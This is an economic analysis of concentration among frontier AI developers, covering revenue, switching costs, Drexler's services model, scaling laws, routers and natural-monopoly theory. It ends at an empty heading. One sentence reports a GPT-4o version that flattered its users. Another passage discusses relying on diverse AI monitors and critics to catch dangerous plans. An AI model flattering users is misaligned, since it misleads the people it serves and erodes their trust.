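The two companies also count revenue differently. When someone buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps a fee, which Anthropic records as a marketing cost instead of subtracting it from revenue. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to about a sixth of revenue. Subtracting a sixth from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would still leave about $14 billion, so the accounting difference is unlikely to explain its lead over OpenAI.

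Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is new. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which implies about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic needed the whole second half of 2025 to bring in that much. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was well ahead, although both companies grew by just under 50 percent in that quarter.

Comparable figures for the other three developers are harder to find. Google reports revenue from business use of its Gemini models as part of its cloud division, and Meta uses much of its AI to sell advertising and keep people on Facebook and Instagram. An HHI based on revenue from frontier models would therefore need a lot of guesswork.

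The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had 32 percent of usage among business customers in 2025, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. Those three shares alone would give an HHI of 2,049, above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The Tech Portal names no source for the figures, but they appear to match a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo gains if Anthropic looks like the market leader, so these numbers deserve much less weight than the filed accounts.

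### How easily customers can switch

Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Its own commitments to buy cloud computing were at least $475 billion, about 44 times as much. Anthropic has started offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would make switching harder.

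Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, but the five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. If one of them moved to a competitor, Anthropic's revenue would fall noticeably straight away.

Public evidence on whether customers switch is mostly indirect. The OECD cites *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Demirer and colleagues, as evidence that turnover among the best-value models affects both large incumbents and specialist AI companies. The paper uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a product that makes switching easy, so they probably change models more readily than a bank that has built its procedures around a single model.

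Sales in late 2026 seem to have followed the quality of new models. OpenAI's sales rose sharply after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled in October and November. People familiar with the business blamed the stall largely on a disappointing successor, GPT-6.2. thezvi links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to several Claude models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's new model. Anthropic released the better-received Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October.

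These explanations were made after the fact, and they don't establish that customers left. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion during the stall. Many businesses may have kept their existing supplier and spent new money on another. Using several suppliers is fairly convenient, since a company can buy competing models through the same cloud account, but revenue totals don't show how many companies do it.

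Falling prices are another sign of competition. The OECD's price index for language models, which adjusts for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving about once a year. But the index measures the price per token, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

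Prices can also fall without reducing the seller's margin. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. If competition had forced prices down towards the cost of running the models, that margin should have shrunk. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, and a company in that position has little reason to undercut its rivals. Its margin may come under more pressure once the capacity it has ordered arrives.

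These data suggest a contested oligopoly. The revenue leader has changed within a year, and customers are free enough to change it again, but the membership of the leading group looks harder to change. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's commitments had reached nearly $900 billion by November 2026. Anthropic's IPO, one of the largest on record, sold about 956 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It raised roughly $79 billion, less than a tenth of what the company has committed to spend. A newcomer might manage with less money, but it would have to compete for chips with companies that have already reserved capacity for years ahead.

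### Agents tied to personal accounts

Agents could make customers less willing to leave, von Thun argues in the opinion article *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*. Von Thun is the European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. People can change chatbots by opening a different website. But an agent may have learned someone's preferences over many months and have access to their email, calendar and bank account. To switch, they would have to teach a new agent their preferences and reconnect every account. Von Thun also points out that Google bundles its Gemini agent with Search and Android, and Meta bundles its agent, Muse, with WhatsApp and Instagram.

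Agents of this kind very likely do make switching harder, but how much harder is still unclear, because von Thun draws comparisons with search engines and social media and doesn't measure how often people change agents. He also accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. The OECD expects a similar effect in businesses, where security worries could make it harder to change supplier as agents gain deeper access to company computer systems. Those worries could also lead customers to buy their AI and their security software from the same large firm.

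Someone who is tied to an agent isn't necessarily tied to one base model, because an independent company could replace the model and keep its users' preferences and connections, much as a tutoring app can. But most of the agents von Thun lists belong to companies that train their own frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Users of those agents may well stay with the same developer's models even when a rival's are better.

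That would weaken the link between model quality and sales, though not equally for every developer. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use, and many of them use Claude through software that they could switch to another model. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers and more than a billion weekly users, so it could offer a personal agent to far more people.

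## Why general models displaced separately trained services

In 2019, most AI products did a single job that engineers had trained them to do, so people could reasonably expect more capable AI to be a much larger collection of such systems. Eric Drexler gave a detailed account of how such a collection could match or exceed human experts at every task, even if no single system could do everything.

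### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against a picture of advanced AI that was common among safety researchers. In that picture, developers eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that pursues its own goals and keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. Drexler thought researchers should first ask what work people want AI to do, and only then what kind of system could do it.

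He defines a service as a task performed for a client, either a person or another program. A typical service delivers a limited result, in limited time, with limited resources. His main example is translation. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another, and the job ends when the text is finished.

Services can use other services. The software in a self-driving car, for example, combines services for perception, planning and steering. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and services as tiles that cover parts of it. If a new task falls in a gap, slower and more expensive services develop a new tile to fill it. The collection is generally intelligent because it can always be extended in this way, which is why he calls it *comprehensive* AI services.

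The extension depends on automating AI research. Drexler argues that advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those involved in AI research. Developing a service means interpreting what the client wants, proposing designs, building and testing the service, monitoring its performance and upgrading it. A separate service could do each step, with people giving directions and judging the results. By 2017, researchers were already using software to search for better neural network designs, although people still had to decide where the software should search.

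AI progress could then accelerate without any system modifying itself. The developer trains a system, freezes it and distributes copies. A separate development process gathers experience from all the copies and uses it to build the next version. Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that together supply millions of miles of driving experience a day.

He therefore saw no practical need for AGI agents. Automated research offers a way to improve AI without self-improving agents, which people had argued would inevitably become AGI agents. A collection that can produce any service on demand already has the value that was supposed to make AGI agents too useful not to build. He also saw little to gain from merging skills. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little knowledge in common, so specialist systems can learn them in parallel. In AI, he wrote, generality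 is "a challenge, not a default". He still expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it.

Drexler said much less about who would build the services. AI research in 2019 was spread across many companies and universities, and he thought it could stay that way. But he also expected automation to favour organisations with private tools and large corporate resources, and he warned that rapidly accelerating progress could concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leader. He concluded that the services model is compatible with both outcomes.

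Some readers took Drexler's model to imply a market with many suppliers. In the blog post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson described Drexler's services as "often supplied by separate firms". Hanson called a service "lumpy" if it covers so many tasks that splitting it up would be inefficient. He compared the question of how lumpy AI services would be to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. Most companies buy a great deal, and Hanson thought the history of business and software gave little reason to expect enormous lumps.

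Other critics did expect general models. Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who argued from image recognition and language processing that a system trained as a whole tends to outperform one that engineers have assembled from designed parts. Shah agreed that services would come first, because they need less computing power, but predicted that a single general system would eventually do better at most tasks.

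Richard Ngo made the argument that has held up best. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, so if many AI services need similar faculties, combining them would probably be more efficient (Ngo, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, 2019). A combined system that could learn new tasks quickly would be more efficient still, because nobody would have to retrain it for each one. Ngo also doubted that people could divide complex work into neatly separate parts. While writing his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would form that impression and pass it to another that did the writing.

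### Barnett's cost example

By 2023 GPT-4 could translate, write software and answer medical questions. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that year that Drexler's account needed an update because it left out foundation models. Many readers had imagined companies training a new model from scratch for every task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, though Barnett allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Training a separate model for each task could make sense while training was cheap, but it would be extremely wasteful once good performance took something like 10²⁵ operations.

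Barnett illustrated the waste with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task separately. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For *n* tasks, in billions of dollars:

separate training = 1,000 × *n*

general model = 999 + 1 × *n*

The first task costs $1 trillion with either approach. With a general model, each additional task costs a thousandth as much, so ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of the $10 trillion they would cost with separate training.

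The result depends on how much the separate systems cost. If a narrow system cost only $20 billion to train from scratch, a company would need at least 53 tasks before the general model became cheaper. So the example is a good argument for sharing the cost of difficult tasks that need broad knowledge, but a weaker one for easy tasks.

Barnett drew three conclusions. The first is that automation could reach many tasks at once, because a company that has paid for the general model can automate them soon afterwards. He qualified this by noting that each generation of GPT had been somewhat more general than the last. He guessed that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training compute. Sales so far look more gradual, since Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast but over several generations of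 models.

He also concluded that only a few companies could supply the best general models, because the fixed cost is so high, and that a developer using a hundredth of the leader's compute would have practically no market share. The first claim has held up well, and fixed costs explain much of it. The second looks too strong if it refers to compute alone, because a developer with better methods, or one that can learn from the leaders' work, can make up for a lot of missing compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, comfortably outscores GPT-4 but used only an estimated fiftieth as much compute as xAI's Grok-3.

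Barnett's last conclusion is that most important AI systems would be modified versions of a few base models and could inherit their flaws. He thought this risk might be roughly offset because a small number of developers would be easier to control. Experiments on shared failures provide evidence about the risk of inherited flaws, and the record of regulation provides evidence about whether a small number of developers is easier to control.

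Barnett still expected some specialisation, because large general models are expensive to run. A translation company could fine-tune a general model and compress it until it was cheap to run but still translated well enough. An AI working as a chief executive might need to be as general as possible.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and conceded that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology now provided translation, summaries, conversation and code. This weakened his claim that a unified general system would be harder to build than a collection of services. He called the damage significant but not decisive.

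But Drexler thought the main idea had survived, because a general model can still fill a narrow role. A company can assign that role through instructions, fine-tuning or limits on what the model can access, and the model's broader knowledge often makes it better at the job. He continued to see AI as a set of services and saw no persuasive case for giving one powerful agent open-ended goals.

This is a fair defence of the safety argument, which was always about what a system does and how long it keeps going. It is less convincing as a defence of the forecast, because if a service can be any model doing any limited task, almost any AI industry would match the forecast, including one in which a single company owned every model.

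In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". He compares a well-designed AI system to an institution that runs a space programme. In such a system, several models propose competing plans, people choose between them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and monitors report problems. He claims that systems with many components have become dominant, citing a 2024 observation by Berkeley researchers that the best results increasingly come from such systems. This is evidence about how engineers assemble products, but it doesn't show how many organisations train the models inside them.

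### Scaling laws and transfer between tasks

Barnett's argument holds only if spending more on a general model predictably improves it and what the model learns carries over to new tasks.

The evidence for the first comes from scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's error to its size and training data. The error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

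L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though other researchers later disputed the exact values.

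The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The two models took a similar amount of compute to train, and Chinchilla did better on most tests, as the formula implied.

The exponents also show why frontier models are so expensive. Doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the error caused by a model's limited size. Developers can keep improving models by spending more, but each improvement costs more than the last, and the expense is easier to justify if the improvement helps with thousands of tasks. However, the formula predicts only average error on text. Lower error usually means better performance on tests, but the formula doesn't predict how much better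 the next model will be at a particular task, such as reading a hospital's records.

Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured transfer directly in 2021. They trained some models on English text and then fine-tuned them on the programming language Python, and they trained others on Python alone. They then asked how much extra Python the second group would need to reach the same loss as the first. That amount is the "effective data transferred", and for small fine-tuning datasets it followed this rule:

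D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N is again the number of parameters and k is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplied the data transferred by 2.4, so larger models benefited more from what they had learned elsewhere. Using ten times more Python multiplied it by only 1.5, so transfer was most valuable when examples of the new task were scarce. With plenty of Python, earlier training on English could even make a model perform worse.

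OpenAI saw something similar with Codex, a 2021 programming model it made by fine-tuning GPT models on code. Starting from a model already trained on English text made training faster but didn't improve the final accuracy, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

These results help explain where Drexler's picture still holds. DeepMind trained AlphaFold specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, using large databases of biological data. Knowledge of unrelated subjects, such as contracts or cooking, would hardly have helped. Much office work is different. A hospital that wants discharge letters summarised, for instance, has few labelled examples, and the work depends on language, medicine and common sense, which a general model has already learned.

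### General and specialised models on the same tests

In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on text that was about half financial. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year Li and colleagues gave GPT-4, a general model, several of the same tests. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 percent right and BloombergGPT got 43 percent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial documents.

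GPT-4 used around a hundred times as much training compute as Bloomberg's model, so the test can't show that general training is better for the same money. But the unequal budgets are part of Barnett's point. OpenAI could spend that much because it could sell GPT-4 to every industry, while Bloomberg had little reason to spend it on finance alone.

Google's specialised medical model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In November 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2 percent from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. They showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and asked each question several times with the answer options in a different order. With simple prompts, GPT-4 scored about 82 percent, below Med-PaLM 2. A year later, the same group reported 96 percent for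 OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that didn't need these prompting techniques.

Med-PaLM 2 was a fine-tuned version of Google's general model PaLM 2, so the contest was between two ways of adapting a general model. No separately trained medical system was competitive.

A cleaner comparison than these 2023 and 2024 results came in February 2025, when OpenAI tested its own models on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. One model, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for generating, testing and selecting solutions. Under contest rules it scored 213 points out of 600. The newer and more general o3 scored 396, enough for a gold medal, without the hand-designed strategy. It had learned some similar methods in training, such as writing a simple, slow program to check a faster one. OpenAI had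 also put more training into o3, so the result shows that its next general model overtook its specialised one, but not whether specialising o3 would have helped further.

Google's MedGemma, also from 2025, is the best case here for specialisation. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7 percent on MedQA. According to Google, that was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost. MedGemma too was adapted from a general model, Google's open-weight Gemma 3.

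| Test | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations from company reports, 2023 | BloombergGPT, 43% | GPT-4, 76% |
| MedQA, 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% | GPT-4 with special prompting, 90.2% |
| Informatics olympiad, 2025 | o1-ioi, 213 points | o3, 396 points |
| MedQA, 2025 | MedGemma 27B, 87.7% | DeepSeek R1, up to 3 points higher |

All of these models are now well behind the frontier, and most of the tests are public exam questions, which some models may have seen in training. Developers also ran several of the comparisons on their own products. Still, across three quite different fields, the general model usually scores higher, and the specialised model's best remaining advantage is price.

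### Routers, small models and teams of agents

A customer who cares about price can use a router, which is software that sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere released RouteLLM, which chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral, a cheaper open-weight model from Mistral. It kept 95 percent of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by more than 85 percent on a test of conversation, 45 percent on a test of general knowledge and 35 percent on school mathematics. The savings came from sending easy requests to Mixtral, so they were smaller when most of the questions were hard.

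Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, would take this much further. They propose "expert orchestration", in which *judge* models assess thousands of other models for qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. Routers then use these assessments to send each question, or part of a question, to a suitable specialist. They expect this to make a few large companies less dominant, because a small team could win work by excelling at one thing. Many of them work at Martian, a company that sells model routing, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

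The case for separately trained services relies on comparisons with other fields, and some of these fit AI badly. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains that an excellent lawyer who also types fast should still hire a typist because the lawyer's hours are limited. But a developer can run as many copies of its best model as it has chips for, so the sensible reason to give work to a weaker model is that it uses less computing power. That matters while chips are scarce, but it would matter less if computing became cheap.

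They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent judges, each right more than half the time, is more reliable than one judge. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If all three run on the same base model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70 percent. Many of the thousands of downloadable models are adapted from a few open-weight base models, so a panel of specialists may be much less independent than it seems.

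Quirke and colleagues concede that most people still use one general model for everything. They say users like the convenience of a single interface, so excellent specialized models struggle to find customers. Big developers can also offer routing themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a built-in router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, so users got much of the benefit of routing without leaving OpenAI.

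Small models may threaten the large developers more when AI agents do repetitive work. An agent that books travel might call a model hundreds of times to fill in forms or convert dates, and it doesn't need a frontier model for that. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that small models would eventually do most such work. They estimated that small models could take over between 40 and 70 percent of the calls to large models in three open-source agent systems, but they did not run the systems with the replacements. If they are right, frontier developers could lose a lot of routine business and keep the difficult work.

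Other products divide one job among several agents. In a system Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 plans a research task and gives parts of it to agents running on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, this system did 90 percent better than a single agent running on Opus 4, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Some of the gain probably came from doing more computation.

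Microsoft went further the same year with a diagnostic system in which a single model played a panel of doctors, including one who proposed diagnoses, one who challenged them and one who tracked the cost of tests. With o3 as the model, the system correctly diagnosed 80 percent of a set of difficult published cases. On its own, o3 diagnosed about 79 percent, but the tests it ordered cost more than three times as much. The system divides the work as Drexler envisioned, but uses the same model for every role.

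These systems also support one of Ngo's objections. He argued that whatever coordinated the services would need a broad understanding of the world, so a powerful general system would reappear as the coordinator. In Anthropic's system, the coordinator is the strongest and most general of the models used.

A system with several parts can therefore still rely on models from one developer. ChatGPT's router, Anthropic's research team and Microsoft's panel all have distinct parts, but one developer trained all the models in each. RouteLLM combined models from two developers, and a company that uses it could add a third developer or drop one. Only this kind of arrangement spreads the market among more developers. A product built on one developer's models depends on that developer until its maker switches, however many agents it contains.

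### What CAIS got right and wrong

Drexler was right that companies would mostly sell AI as services, with customers paying for tokens, subscriptions or finished tasks. He was also right that developers would keep training largely separate from use. They generally release a fixed version of a model and later replace it with a new one, although a product can store notes about its user between releases.

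His account of automated research has held up better than the one he was arguing against, in which a machine rewrites itself. Developers already use models to write code, generate training data and grade other models' answers, while people still choose the goals. Nothing in the services model guarantees that people will keep that role.

Drexler's clearest mistake was to expect diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover the whole range of human knowledge. For work that depends on language and reasoning, training on everything at once turned out to be cheaper, even for producing narrow skills. Ngo and Shah were closer to right. Separate training has lasted mainly in fields such as protein structure.

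Drexler's claim that general agents add no compelling value is still disputed, but customers are buying agents that carry out long and varied tasks, and he accepted in 2023 that developers would probably build general agents. Most of these agents still work on tasks people assign them, so his distinction between a limited task and an open-ended goal remains useful. One question about loss of control is whether general capability would be safer spread across many cooperating agents than held in a single agent.

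The wide market of separate suppliers did not appear at the frontier, but the expectation that it would came more from Hanson's reading of Drexler than from Drexler's forecast. Drexler's model allowed for a handful of frontier developers.

The concentration weakens Drexler's safety case more. He called diversity among AI systems essential to independent checks, and he relied on separately developed critics and monitors to catch a bad plan or a dangerous design. He assumed that diverse systems would be easy to get because developers would produce so many. A company can still get some diversity by having one developer's model check another's, but it has to choose to do this and pay for it, and only a few frontier developers are available.

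## Why high fixed costs favour a few firms, and what works against them

### Average cost and natural monopoly

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers the model later attracts. If F is the cost of training, q the number of units the developer sells and c the cost of serving one unit, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose training a model costs $2 billion and serving each unit, such as a long conversation or a finished piece of code, costs $1. A developer that sells one billion units has to charge $3 for each to break even, while one that sells four billion needs only $1.50. The larger developer could charge $2 and make a profit of $2 billion, but a smaller rival that matched the price would lose $1 on every unit. Economists call this fall in average cost as sales grow *economies of scale*.

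*Economies of scope* are the savings a firm makes by producing several things together. Barnett's example is one general model that serves many tasks. Vipra and Korinek saw only "some" economies of scope in 2023, but a year later they expected very large ones.

An industry is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several firms could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is total cost and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two parts of the total output Q. In the example, one developer can supply four billion units for $6 billion. Two developers that split the market would spend $8 billion between them, because each has to pay for training.

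With this formula, a second firm always adds another F, so one firm is always cheaper. But the saving is a smaller share of the total when serving costs are higher. At four billion units, the second firm raises the total by a third. At 40 billion units, one firm spends $42 billion and two spend $44 billion, less than 5 percent more. Lower prices or a better choice of products could easily be worth that much to customers. The formula also assumes that a developer can serve any number of customers at $1 each. In practice, it runs out of chips and has to rent or build more on much the same terms as its rivals.

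*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that fixed costs the size of OpenAI's don't shut rivals out. It compares a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for serving users and more than $10 billion in yearly revenue.

Goldstein and Salib's comparison leaves out a lot of fixed cost. A developer also pays for researchers, experiments and failed training runs, and has to start on the next model within months. Anthropic's accounts suggest that these costs are now larger than the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $16 billion and kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, so serving customers cost roughly $2.4 billion. Its total compute and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion. Some of the difference may have gone on free users or idle capacity, but most of it was probably research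 and training. Goldstein and Salib are right that the ratio of fixed cost to market size is what matters, but in 2026 that ratio looks less favourable to new entrants than they suggest.

### When a bigger market means more research instead of more firms

If F stayed at $2 billion while sales of AI grew, more developers could afford to enter. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why that may not happen. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Firms choose how much to spend on others, called *endogenous* sunk costs, such as advertising and research.

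A textbook model shows the difference. Suppose buyers spend a total of S, and *n* equal firms each decide how much to produce. In the simplest version each firm's revenue is S/n, and it keeps a fraction 1/n of that after its running costs. It therefore has S/n² left to cover F. Firms keep entering until that only just covers it:

S/n² = F, so n = √(S/F)

If buyers spend $32 billion and each firm's fixed cost, F, is $2 billion, the market has room for four firms. If buyers' spending quadruples to $128 billion and F stays the same, it has room for eight. But if each firm also quadruples its research spending, raising F to $8 billion, there is still room for only four.

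Firms raise research spending when buyers will pay for quality. The best product is worth more in a bigger market, so each firm spends more to develop it, and a firm that doesn't loses its customers. Sutton's theory predicts that the number of firms in such industries stays below some limit, however large the market becomes.

Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared industries with the two kinds of sunk cost and found support for most of Sutton's predictions. Minimum concentration was higher in industries where firms competed through advertising or research, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew. This is good evidence for the general mechanism, though the study predates commercial foundation models by decades.

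AI seems to fit the textbook model of an industry with high fixed costs. According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled each year for 15 years. In the textbook model, the market would have to triple every year to support the same number of developers. They link this pressure to the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of three start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. They also expect the market to grow quickly, but they don't predict whether it will grow faster than spending on compute. Since then Anthropic's revenue has far more than tripled each year, so the leaders at least have been able to keep up.

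The theory also depends on how many customers want the best model. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) sees significant uncertainty about how much of the market will go to AI that is merely "good enough". A company that wants its invoices sorted may not pay extra for a model that can prove theorems. If most spending goes on simple work like this, a developer with a large research budget wins only the top part of the market.

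### From near-cost prices to high margins

In 2024, many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra, writing that year, compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit. In the example above, both developers would end up charging $1, and each would lose the $2 billion it spent on training.

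Low prices like these are evidence of fierce competition, but they can't last. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platform markets also went through years when companies entered rapidly and lost a lot of money. Investors paid for the losses because each hoped to own a survivor. Eventually most companies gave up, and the survivors began to charge monopoly prices.

By 2026 prices were well above running costs. The analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies' margins had "really skyrocketed" over a year and a half and that Anthropic had started to make a profit in the second quarter. But Anthropic made a small operating loss again in the third quarter, according to its filing.

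Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead compares the industry to a Cournot oligopoly of three or four firms with extremely high barriers to entry, according to Stellar Moments' summary of a 2026 interview. In Cournot's theory, firms commit to a quantity first and the price then adjusts, so competition doesn't push the price all the way down to cost. That suits an industry in which companies order computing capacity years ahead. The formula for the number of firms in the last section comes from the same theory. With four equal firms, it gives a margin of 25 cents in the dollar, far below Anthropic's 85 cents. The theory leaves out the scarcity of computing capacity and the differences between models, which could explain much of the gap. Amodei says that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, and Goldstein and Salib expect some customers to keep paying for more than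 one.

### Compute, data and talent

A newcomer with enough money still has to obtain compute, data and talent, which Korinek and Vipra identify as the main inputs to a model. Early entrants have advantages in all three.

Compute will probably remain a bottleneck. Scaling laws make the problem worse for newcomers because they help developers predict what a larger training run will achieve, which makes raising money for it less risky. Companies that already have capital and chips can therefore plan several generations ahead.

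Training data has become harder to get since the first companies collected it. By 2024, 79 percent of American news sites blocked the software that OpenAI uses to collect text. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while other companies have to buy data or do without. Developers can also generate synthetic data with existing models, or let a model learn by practising in simulated environments. Both methods reduce the need for human text but take more computing power, so they partly replace the data barrier with a computing barrier.

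Experienced researchers are scarce, and they want to work where they can run large experiments with talented colleagues. A new company often has to hire them from leading companies and pay them extra to move. Training more researchers takes years, and universities find it harder to keep the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

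xAI overcame all these obstacles within 17 months, so a very rich entrant could still buy its way into the top three in 2023 and 2024. Staying there has been harder. By September 2026 xAI had slipped to roughly half a year behind the best models.

### Market tipping

A market "tips" when one firm's lead attracts so many customers that rivals can't recover. Korinek and Vipra consider four forces that helped tip digital platform markets: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and customers' reluctance to switch.

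Network effects are much weaker for AI models than for social media. Facebook becomes more useful to people when their friends join, but a new ChatGPT user does little to make it more useful to others. The main exception is data, because the developer of a popular model collects more conversations, which it can use to improve the next model and attract more users.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that this loop will eventually produce a natural monopoly. Its model uses the ratio η/μ, where η is the strength of the feedback from data and μ is the rate at which data loses its value. Several firms can coexist if this ratio is below a critical value, but above it the market tends towards one firm. The paper argues that the AI industry shifted from coexistence towards monopoly as developers moved from public text to human feedback and synthetic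 data.

The assumption about synthetic data is the weak point, because a developer can generate such data without any customers. Its growing importance therefore doesn't by itself favour the company with the most users. Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Reasoning models improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Engineers have to design good problems and environments for this, and more conversations with the public don't help much. Too much training on users' reactions can even do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

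User data could matter more in future. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's work by watching a job on video and directing a person. Even then, extra data may help less and less. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, expect feedback loops to favour large developers at first and then weaken, so that smaller ones can reach similar quality. On present evidence, firms seem more likely to drop out because research costs rise than because a rival has more user data.

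### Vertical integration

A company is vertically integrated if it operates at more than one stage of production. This can benefit customers, because separate chip, cloud and model companies would each add a profit margin to the price, whereas a company that does all three can add just one. Korinek and Vipra worry about *foreclosure*, in which an integrated company denies its rivals something they need or gives them a worse version of it.

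*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model and also runs an application that competes with its customers' products. The quality of application *i* is

Qᵢ = αqᵢ + (1 − α)eᵢ

Here *q* is the quality of service the application gets from the AI model, such as speed and reliability, *e* is the effort of the application's maker, and α is the share of the application's quality that depends on the AI model. Suppose α is 0.6 and a rival's effort is 0.8. If the developer cuts the rival's service from 1 to 0.7, the quality of the rival's application falls from 0.92 to 0.74. The rival would have to raise its effort from 0.8 to 1.25 to make up the difference, which may be impossible.

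When the developer degrades the service, it loses some sales of model access, but its own application gains customers. In the economic model, its incentive to do this is stronger when applications are very profitable, and weaker when it earns a good price for access or when new competitors can enter easily.

Developers have favoured some customers over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. In a July 2025 interview with Amodei, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz said that Anthropic had cut off access to its best models for Windsurf, a coding tool. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf at the time, so Anthropic may simply have been unwilling to supply its main competitor. Either way, Windsurf lost a model it relied on because two developers were competing.

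### How followers catch up

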